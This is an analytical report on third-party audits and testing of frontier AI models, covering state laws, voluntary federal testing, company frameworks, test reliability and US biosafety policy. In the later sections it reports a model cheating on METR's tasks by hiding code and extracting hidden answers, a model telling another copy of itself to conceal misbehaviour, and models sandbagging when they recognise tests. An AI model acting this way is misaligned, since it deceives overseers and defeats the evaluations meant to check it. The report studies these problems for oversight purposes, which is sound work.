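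A company can avoid a separate Illinois process by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rule must require independent third-party audits at least as strict in substance as those in Illinois. This is a sensible safeguard because it prevents a weak federal reporting rule from replacing the audit by this route.

### California's new rules for auditors

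California passed two acts about auditors in September 2026. SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a class of "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency designates for their expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish what applicants have to show, how it will choose among them and when it will suspend or end a designation.

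The criteria must cover expertise, methods and conflicts of interest. An organization may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. It must not depend on that company for its operations or management, a requirement close to the European wording. Each designated organization must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its standards, methods and funding.

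The act expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing, deploying or operating a model in California. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. The incentive it offers is that if someone sues a company over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard under the act is relevant evidence, although it does not settle the case. That could matter more to a large developer than a $1 million fine, because damages after a catastrophe would not be capped in this way.

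The other act, AB 1405, covers the registration of AI auditors. It became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes the version before the committee in July 2025, which would have enrolled auditors through the Government Operations Agency and set minimum standards for audits that other state laws require. Under that version, other statutes would have determined when an audit was required.

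California will have an official list of auditors that developers don't have to use, while Illinois will require audits but keep no such list. Both deadlines fall on 1 January 2028. A developer looking for an Illinois auditor could reasonably start with California's list once it exists, since the two states' rules on fees and competence are similar. But approval in California would not prove that an auditor can evaluate a virology test. SB 813 covers the general ability to assess risks, and it refers to models "in operation", which fits an audit after release better than a test before it.

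### Federal testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Department of Commerce's successor to the US AI Safety Institute, tests models from developers that agree to cooperate. Unlike the audits in Illinois, its tests can serve as a review of the result before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had worked with the American and British institutes and with private evaluators on its model o3. It gave outside assessors early versions of the model as well as the final candidates for release. Testing the final candidates matters because results from an early version may not hold for the released product.

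OpenAI also says its partnerships with CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute led to concrete improvements in its systems. As the company being tested, OpenAI has an interest in appearing cooperative, but its account does specify that the work covered frontier capabilities and safeguards against biological misuse. The account doesn't describe what happens when CAISI and a developer disagree. The European Commission can keep a model off the market, but a testing partnership doesn't give CAISI a similar power.

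The cyber-testing framework of August 2026 is also voluntary for developers, although it came weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. Before a model is released, the tests measure how well it can attack computer systems. The White House finished the framework by the deadline set in an executive order of 2 June, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Talks about the next steps were under way when the framework appeared.

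A voluntary scheme can still work well for cyber capabilities, because a developer that fears a public disaster has reason to want the government's opinion. But the developers most likely to refuse to take part are those in the greatest hurry or with the most to hide, and the framework has no provision for dealing with a refusal.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

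An external auditor of internal controls would do work much like the Illinois audit and might not test any model. The accord could lead to such audits before 2028, when Illinois starts requiring them. The accord probably could not replace the Illinois audits, because Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if that substitute requires the audit.

### What company policies commit developers to

Because so little is compulsory, much depends on the companies' own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the policies of twelve developers in 2025. It used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. The graders gave each company a percentage score on every criterion, with supporting quotations, their reasoning and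 a suggested improvement.

Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from commitments that at least one competitor had already made. The gap was widest in governance, where a company combining the best practices would have scored 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies got zero for internal audit. A company without internal auditors has nobody whose job is to check that it arranged the outside tests it promised in its policy.

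The finding about discretion matters most for outside review. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. An outsider could not identify what would trigger action under such a policy. The graders acknowledge that this flexibility may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. They also warn that they scored the companies' written policies, not their conduct, so a company with a vague policy may still test with outsiders often.

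The scores predate the current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, which dates from February 2026 and relies on published risk reports. METR's critical review of one of those reports, described earlier, shows that outsiders can challenge the company's reasoning in public. But Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. So even if a reviewer persuaded Anthropic that its safeguards were inadequate, the policy would let it continue development if a rival was close.

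OpenAI addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers frontier models under SB 53 and models with systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, and in some cases to internal use where a model might get around oversight. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which contains the "Critical" threshold that GPT-6 Astra reached, remains the basis of its safety work.

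OpenAI says that outside assessments protect it against "self-confirmation" and have shaped its decisions about releases. Its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published in May 2026, recommends ways to design evaluations that can validly assess frontier models.

In September 2026 OpenAI went further and set out what it wants assessors to examine, according to *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026). The document centres on the safety case, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. A safety case must state its assumptions, its uncertainties and the remaining risk. OpenAI expects several assessors to take different parts of a case according to their expertise. They would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the case, and whether the training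 rewards deception.

OpenAI wants safety cases to be assessed by outsiders for training and evaluation as well as for release. An assessor could therefore challenge the company's conclusion about a model and also ask whether a planned cyber test has adequate containment. None of the three state laws provides for outside review of a planned test's containment. The document also invites attacks on OpenAI's safeguards by testers who partly know how they work, and authorized tests of how agents behave around access controls and sandboxes. Assessors would have to give developers time to fix problems before publication, and developers could ask for redactions. A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a working attack, but if it lasts until after the launch, the public learns of the problem too late to object to the release.

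### The pledges to embed evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with continuing access, instead of receiving a finished model for a few days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, and Anthropic committed to using them without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same.

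Ten days later OpenAI announced that it would open its models to independent scrutiny earlier in development, and Constantin describes its document for assessors as the basis for that promise. Evaluators have also published their own minimum conditions for embedding, which cover ownership and pay. The pledges have thus led both sides to write down terms, which is useful preparation, but a published finding that changed a training run or delayed a release would be far stronger evidence that the arrangement works.

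These pledges, if kept, could fix the timing problem that the Illinois audit does not solve. An evaluator already inside the company can object before a launch and needs less time to learn how the system works. But the company still decides whether to let the evaluator in and whether to act on the objection. A sensible next step would be for Anthropic and OpenAI to write the pledge into the frameworks they publish under SB 53, so that breaking it could lead to a fine.

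### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Trigger | What someone reviews | Timing | Exemption | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A large frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model | Nothing by law; the developer discloses any third-party involvement | Before or at release; in force since January 2026 | Revenue of $500 million or less, for the risk disclosures | Up to $1 million per violation, including breach of the company's own framework |
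| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Before or at release, from January 2027 | Same revenue line; academic research at accredited universities in the state | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Being a large frontier developer | Compliance with the act and the company's own framework | Yearly from January 2028, not tied to a release | Companies that follow a designated federal rule with equivalent audits | Published report; fines as in New York |
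| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | An auditor seeks official status | The auditor, not a model | SB 813 criteria due by January 2028 | SB 813 obliges no developer to hire an auditor | Under SB 813, the state can end a designation, and an audit can serve as evidence in court |
| CAISI testing | The developer agrees | The model's capabilities and safeguards | Can come before release | Any developer may decline | No power to block a release |
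| Cyber-testing framework | The developer accepts the invitation | The model's ability to attack computer systems | Before wide release | Any developer may decline | None for refusing |
| White House Accord | A company signs | Internal controls, by an external auditor | Signed September 2026 | Companies that did not sign | Not legally enforceable |
| OpenAI's principles for assessors | OpenAI gives assessors access | Safety cases, including those for testing, and safeguards | From training to release | OpenAI controls access | Findings published after time for fixes |
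| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Anthropic and OpenAI admit evaluators | The company's work from the inside | Continuing | Companies that made no pledge | Damage to reputation, unless a framework includes the pledge |

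## What makes an internal result reliable enough to stand alone

If no rule requires an outside test, a developer may base its release decision entirely on its own result. How much support that result needs depends on whether the test found a dangerous capability.

A result showing that a model has a dangerous capability needs little further support. If a model breaks into a test network in a run that the developer has checked for cheating, it can break into that network. Such a result can still be wrong, for example if the answers were in the training data or an automatic grader accepted a wrong answer. But this mistake usually leads to an unnecessary safeguard.

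"The model cannot do this" is a broad claim, because it covers all the prompts, tools and routes to harm that the testers didn't try. A company that gets this result can skip expensive safeguards, so it has a reason to stop testing.

### What has to hold before "cannot" is believable

Suppose Alder, the invented company in the earlier examples, reports that its new model, Alder 6, cannot give a beginner significant help with a biological weapon. Seven conditions must hold before anyone should accept this claim on Alder's word.

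Alder needs a complete threat scenario. If its staff imagine only a user who asks for written instructions, they won't test whether the model can diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph. The model then looks harmless because they didn't test the kind of help a beginner may need most.

The tasks must also track the real hazard, which for a negative result means that any model capable of the harm would pass them. Easy tasks are therefore the most useful for this purpose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a multiple-choice laboratory test on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly can't give expert advice on real laboratory work, which is harder. A score above 60% is only weak evidence of danger and calls for more tests. A model could fail a very hard test and still be good enough to help a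 beginner. Bad marking can also fail a capable model, for example when an answer key accepts only one unit of measurement and rejects correct answers given in another.

The format of the questions can also hide a capability. OpenAI's o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one right answer per question. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models on the harder version it recommends, where the model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). Scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling. A developer seeking the EU's "similarly safe" exemption could have used the equal scores on the easier version to argue that nothing had changed.

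Elicitation can change a score a great deal. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single technique, such as training a model to use tools, raised a model's performance to that of a significantly larger one. In their hypothetical example, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with better software around it, and 63.7% when it also gets more computing time and the best of five answers counts. If Alder's threshold were 60%, only the last test would show that the model had crossed it.

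Averages can mislead in the same way. A model that gets a step right once in ten attempts looks weak. But a user who tries 20 times, and can tell when an answer works, has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% chance of getting it. (This applies more to code than to biology, where checking an answer may take an experiment.)

For its internal result to stand alone, Alder must have tested a model close to the one it sells. If it runs its tests in March and keeps training the model until May, the March score is for a weaker model than the one it releases. McCaslin and colleagues accept tests on an earlier version if the developer estimates how much the released version differs.

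An internal result also needs tests both with the safeguards on and with them off. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues for reporting both. If Alder tests only the finished product, refusals can hide an ability that someone who steals the model or gets past the safeguards could still use. Testing only the unprotected version shows how bad a bypass would be but not how easy, and Alder may wrongly conclude that the released product won't help an attacker.

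Bowen and colleagues tried their approach on four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so their first test used chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%, a difference that the first test could not have shown.

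Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that, in tests, the helpful-only version fell well short of running an influence campaign by itself and the finished model refused to take part in one. Removing safeguards can also make a model worse at a task. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without, so the higher of the two scores is the safer one to use.

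Without a human baseline, it is hard to tell a high score from a low one. o3's score of 44% was about twice the human experts' average, though it looks low on its own. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. (The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, which makes the model look better by comparison.) A poor baseline can mislead in either direction. The model looks more dangerous than it is if the experts had little time or motivation. But if Alder compares its model with a few of the world's best specialists, the model could fall below that baseline and still greatly improve a beginner's chances.

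Finally, Alder should have set its threshold before it saw the score. Otherwise it could see a score of 62% and then set the threshold at 65%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest registering the threshold beforehand, either publicly or with a credible outside body. Alder could still change the threshold later, provided it did so openly. This requires very little outside involvement, since the outside body only has to receive a document and record the date.

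### Declaring the assumptions

A developer can leave several of these conditions out of its report without writing anything false. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to list and justify each assumption behind their tests, and that outside experts should review the justifications. They propose that development stop if a justification is inadequate, as it would if the tests had found an unacceptable danger.

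Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify their assumptions about misuse by people, because evaluators can learn roughly what attackers are able to do and can give themselves advantages that attackers lack, such as a model without safety training. But a model acting on its own might find a route to harm that no person would think of, or deliberately do badly on the test. Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could currently show that a test had revealed everything such a model can do.

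Their approach works well on a common shortcut. Developers often test for a precursor, an ability that they expect a model to acquire before the dangerous one. They then reason as follows:

- a model with the dangerous ability must have the precursor;
- this model does not have the precursor;
- so this model does not have the dangerous ability.

The logic is valid, but the first premise may be false. Suppose Alder fears that its model could take over a company's network, and chooses the discovery of unknown software flaws as the precursor. The model finds none, but an intruder can also log in with a stolen password, which doesn't require finding a flaw.

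The second line is also an inference, because Alder knows only that the model failed some tasks. It has to assume that the tasks measure the precursor and that its elicitation was adequate. If Alder is 90% sure that the precursor is necessary and 90% sure of each of the other two assumptions, and the three are independent, it can be only 0.9³ ≈ 73% sure that the whole argument holds. The remaining 27% is the chance that the argument fails and Alder has to rely on its other evidence, not the chance that the model is dangerous.

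Developers also use missing precursors as reassurance about the next model, which requires the further assumption that the precursor will appear early enough to serve as a warning. If Alder tests only finished models, and Alder 7 acquires the precursor and the dangerous ability in the same training run, the warning comes too late. Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for predicting how large the gap between the two will be, or whether there will be one. They accept that some sequences are fairly predictable. For example, a model will probably write basic programs before it writes complicated code with a hidden back door.

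Their rule for halting development would be very restrictive, since they say many of the assumptions cannot be well justified today. But a regulator could require developers to declare their assumptions without requiring them to halt development. Outside experts can review a list of assumptions without access to the model. For example, they can point out, without any testing, that an intruder could use a stolen password.

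### The STREAM reporting standard

McCaslin and colleagues propose STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups. It covers benchmarks, which are question sets and other tasks with a fixed scoring method. It leaves out uplift trials and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

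| Group | Criteria | What the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat scenario; which scores would rule the capability in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | Number and format of questions; origin of the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how reliably |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version; active safeguards; methods for bringing out ability |
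| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; margin of error and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human participants were, how they scored and under what conditions; or the reason for having none, and another comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion; what would have overturned it; expected near-term progress; time for considering the results; disagreements |

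A grader applies the first five groups to each test separately and can apply the last group once to the whole report. Each criterion has a minimum and a list of further details. Meeting the minimum and most of the details earns 1 point, meeting only the minimum earns 0.5, and missing any part of the minimum earns 0. For elicitation methods, the minimum is a list covering prompts, sampling, tools and supporting software. Full credit also requires details such as the computing limits and how staff designed the prompts.

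Only information in the report itself counts. If a detail is too dangerous to print, the developer can share it with an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's confirmation in the report. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every applicable criterion.

The reports of spring 2025 were far from that. Reed and colleagues graded the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard they had all helped to write and which came out after the reports. OpenAI's account of one laboratory-protocol test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. All three companies missed seven criteria entirely, including those on sample questions, full elicitation details and the evidence that would have changed the conclusion.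 Readers most need the last two to judge a negative result. The reports are more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting seemed to be improving.

With a full STREAM report on Alder 6, a reader could check whether the model had refused a third of the questions, whether a two-point rise exceeded the margin of error, and whether the "experts" in the baseline were virologists. If Alder had registered its threshold with a government institute, the reader could ask the institute to confirm it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), is less demanding. Its minimum includes the purpose of the measurement, the method and the model's specifications.

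STREAM grades only how well a test is reported, so a developer can get full marks for describing a useless test. High marks also don't mean that the model is safe.

### What a reader still has to take on trust

A reader can't tell from a report alone whether staff ran the test as described, left out a run that went badly, or overlooked a software fault that made the model fail. Checking these things requires the logs and raw data, and finding out whether more effort would have raised the score requires access to the model itself.

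Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, whose conclusion METR found inadequately supported, relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. Unlike ordinary readers, METR could ask Anthropic about specific parts of the report, and it received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

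### One set of test runs, three results

Testers with access to a model still need to use judgement, as METR discovered with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

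METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

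| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; far beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure enforces the rules, but it can produce a false negative, because Sol might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with programming it didn't do, although getting round the rules is much of the skill in a cyberattack. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, though this method seems neutral.

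According to Transformer, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos on the standard method. METR published that figure along with two others and considered none of the three robust. A developer could have published the standard figure alone and reassured most readers.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the outside conclusion depended partly on the developer's own data. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

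### Models that recognise tests

A capability test is also reliable only if the model performs as well as it can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes models that can sometimes identify when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. Such deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, could produce a false negative even with excellent tasks.

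*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models underperformed more when experimenters deliberately heightened their awareness of being tested. Coding was an exception, because models stated in their written reasoning that they would do badly but then produced correct code. The researchers suggest that an intention to fail is harder to carry out when the model has to write a program that runs. Coding tasks may therefore be harder to sandbag than question sets. But the experiments were adversarial, so they are weak evidence of how often models sandbag unprompted.

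More recent models seem better at recognising tests. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model said it was being tested significantly more often than its predecessors did, and that its internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had been modest so far.

Developers can search for sandbagging in the transcripts of their tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of one such check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and signs that the tested model had considered either. The sample included partly trained versions as well as the final model, which could help reveal sandbagging that developed late in training. But a check like this works best when the model writes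 down its intention, and it relies on one Claude model to detect sandbagging by another.

METR saw Sol reason about its test environment too. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported them. It might worry more about a later model that appeared to misbehave much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. Finding out whether it had would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, so an outsider who gets a few days with the model before release can't tell either.

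### When the developer assumes the capability is there

A developer can avoid many of these difficulties by not claiming a negative result. Anthropic took this approach when it applied the CB-1 safeguards to Mythos 5.1 as a precaution. If an outsider then proved that the model had crossed the CB-1 threshold, Anthropic would already have the required safeguards in place.

An outside reviewer's time is better spent testing the safeguards. The claim that they hold is another negative claim, since it means that nobody found a way around them. It could be wrong if the developer's testers missed a method of attack, gave up too early or tested an older version of the filters. A second team can disprove it with one successful bypass. Bowen and colleagues also want government institutes to test the model without its safeguards.

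The precaution covers only the threshold that the developer assumes the model has crossed. Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and CB-2 was still a negative result, with the difficulties that brings. The precaution also does not work for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards. The developer of such a model would still have to show that it lacks the capability.

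## Which biological tests come under life-science oversight

Most biology tests of AI models involve only text on a computer and endanger nobody, but some involve living material. In the United States, the main policy on the most hazardous biology is now the Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, which the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July. The policy is about laboratory research and mentions AI in one paragraph. Under that paragraph, an AI test needs independent review only if someone plans to make or alter a dangerous biological agent and federal money pays for it.

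### What counts as dangerous gain-of-function research

The policy bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in ways the policy lists and could seriously harm society. A biological agent is a microorganism, infectious material or a component of either that can harm living things, supplies or the environment. Toxins from living things also count.

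To be DGOF, the research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
3. making the agent resist treatment or prevention, or helping it evade detection;
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues the agent can infect;
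6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as heavy losses in agricultural trade or an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. An experiment that achieves one of the seven outcomes therefore falls outside the definition if the altered agent could do little damage beyond the laboratory.

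"Potential" DGOF research is research that could result in one of the seven outcomes and have such consequences. The policy counts an outcome as potential if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Agencies may fund potential DGOF research only after an independent body has reviewed it to make sure that it isn't actually DGOF.

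A "substantial risk" of a listed outcome rules out federal money, while a "non-trivial likelihood" leads to a review. The policy gives no figures for either. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the official summary, calls the policy "a single, clear standard". But even some scientists who want tighter regulation feared that the vague wording would complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

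The vagueness has one advantage for AI tests, because a definition based on outcomes can cover a newly designed agent. Earlier US policies relied on lists of agents, which would not include it.

### From the researcher's word to the independent review body

Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must attest in writing whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF research. The institution must also attest that it has evaluated the proposal, and a designated official certifies that the application is accurate and truthful. The funding agency then reviews the attestations for projects it is considering, looking for projects the researchers have misjudged.

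If the project may be DGOF or potential DGOF research, the researcher must work with an "institutional review entity", a committee of at least five people with the life-science expertise to review such work and no conflict of interest. The policy encourages institutions to include local residents and members of the institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which reviews the institution's hazardous biological work. The researcher and the review entity write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before the application goes in. If the agency is interested, the researcher and the review entity add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The plan must include any changes to the experiment needed to keep it from becoming DGOF research.

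The agency sends these documents to the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single body for the whole government. The ITPRB should make its recommendation within 90 calendar days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days for emergencies and work critical to national security. The agency makes the final funding decision.

The ITPRB's members are officials and outside experts. The policy lists more than a dozen fields they should cover, including microbiology, biosafety, cybersecurity, ethics, law enforcement and public health. AI is not on the list, although the ITPRB can add fields. Without an AI specialist, it would struggle to judge how likely a model's design is to work. The ITPRB must publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It is independent of the researcher but not of the government, because the funding agencies set it up.

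The ITPRB may also randomly audit up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, in which researchers state that their work is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF. These attestations resemble an AI developer's claim that its model lacks a dangerous capability, and they share its weakness, because a researcher who answers "no" avoids a long review. If a researcher wrongly answers "no" for three projects in one year and the ITPRB audits a full 25% of attestations, the chance that it picks at least one of the three is 1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%. The ITPRB could also audit far fewer attestations, or none.

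An institution can lose its current federal research funding and up to five years of eligibility for new life-science funding over a deliberately false "no". A researcher whose project unexpectedly looks like DGOF research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

### What agencies have put in place

The deadline for establishing the ITPRB was 18 October 2026, 90 days after the policy came out. It is unclear whether the body exists yet. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on 16 November, describes the policy but doesn't mention the ITPRB, and this omission isn't evidence either way.

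The policy gives two conflicting deadlines for the agencies' guidance. One section allows 120 days, which ended on 17 November 2026, and another allows 180 days, which runs to 16 January 2027. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, uses the shorter period in its notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

The agencies cannot process new proposals for potential DGOF research as the policy describes until both the guidance and the ITPRB are in place. All such work remains paused under NIH's notice, as part of a suspension that began with President Trump's executive order of May 2025. It is therefore safest to assume that a federally funded AI test that might count as potential DGOF can't start until the agency confirms that it can.

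In August NIH (2026) also published a draft biosafety policy and took comments until 19 October. NIH's current guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material at institutions it supports. The draft would extend them to laboratory research with known or potential biohazards, including natural agents that cause human disease. It would not cover tests done only on a computer.

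### Whom the policy binds

The policy binds researchers who receive or apply for federal life-science funding, institutions that receive it, and agencies that provide it. Its definition of a research institution includes companies, so an AI developer with a federal biology grant would have much the same duties as a university.

An institution with federal life-science funding must check all its life-science research against the definitions, including projects that someone else pays for. Suppose Alder, the invented AI company, pays a university laboratory to make something that Alder's model designed. If the project is potential DGOF research, the university must identify it and include it in a yearly report to its main federal life-science funder. But the ITPRB reviews only proposals for federal funding, so it would not review this project, and the government might first learn of the experiment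 months after it had ended.

Alder could also build its own laboratory and take no federal life-science money, in which case the policy would only "strongly encourage" it to set up equivalent oversight. According to the policy, companies that don't may hurt their chances of getting federal funding and contracts later. An AI company that sells to the government might take that risk seriously, though the policy doesn't explain how officials would make those decisions.

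According to a footnote in the policy, stopping privately funded DGOF research would require new legislation. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States has no overarching law on biosafety and biosecurity. The only enforceable legal penalties come from the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers listed agents and toxins. A private laboratory that works with a listed agent must follow the program's rules whoever funds the work, but a new agent designed by a model might not be on the list.

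### The rule for computational work

In silico research is biological research done only on computers. The policy has two rules for it:

- The policy applies when a proposal includes plans to create or modify a biological agent that results from in silico research and would meet the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF research.
- Purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". This includes developing models and software, and using them to design new forms of biological agents.

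Research involves an entity of concern if it takes place in a country of concern, or if an institution or individual of concern conducts it outside the United States. Federal agencies publish the lists of these countries, institutions and individuals.

Research that the policy doesn't prohibit can still be subject to its requirements. A university that applies for a federal grant to build a biological design tool has to attest that the project is not dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, because the policy counts bioinformatics as life-science research. The attestation should be easy, since DGOF research has to involve a biological agent, and a digital sequence isn't one.

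The policy that this one replaced (United States Government, 2024) instead encouraged institutions to oversee in silico research that could produce models "directly enabling the design" of a new biological agent or of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. The institution would weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead and, where appropriate, plan how to share the results responsibly. This guidance was voluntary and covered research whatever its source of funding. The executive order of May 2025 rescinded the 2024 policy the day before it was due to take effect.

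The new policy drops that guidance. Instead, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes the group as an oversight body that will review the use of AI in biology, but the policy only asks it to monitor, and nobody has to submit a test to it.

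### Five AI tests under the rule

Suppose a US university uses a federal life-science grant to run five tests on Alder 6.

| Test | Does it need ITPRB review? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A set of virology questions | No | Work in a country of concern, which rules out federal funding |
| An AI agent writes a laboratory protocol | No | Someone plans to carry out the protocol, or the AI agent can control laboratory equipment |
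| A design tool produces a design that nobody makes | No | A plan to make it |
| Novices do laboratory work with harmless material | No | Material or procedures that could produce a dangerous agent |
| The university makes and tests an agent that the model designed | Yes, if the work is potential DGOF research | No review if the product is clearly harmless; no federal funding if the work is DGOF research |

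**The question set** involves no biological agent, however hard or sensitive the questions are. But under the exception for entities of concern, the agency could not fund the work at all if a partner laboratory in a country of concern ran the same questions under the grant, even though the test would be no more hazardous.

**The protocol** is also only text, so whether it would work doesn't affect how the policy applies. The policy is harder to apply when the AI agent can carry out what it writes. The Congressional Research Service describes automated laboratories that can run experiments with little or no human participation. The policy depends on a plan to create or modify a biological agent, but a researcher who gives an AI agent an open-ended task and access to such a laboratory may have no particular experiment in mind. The careful approach would be to base the attestation on everything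 the AI agent could make with the available equipment and materials. The policy doesn't explicitly require this, but the agencies' guidance could usefully do so.

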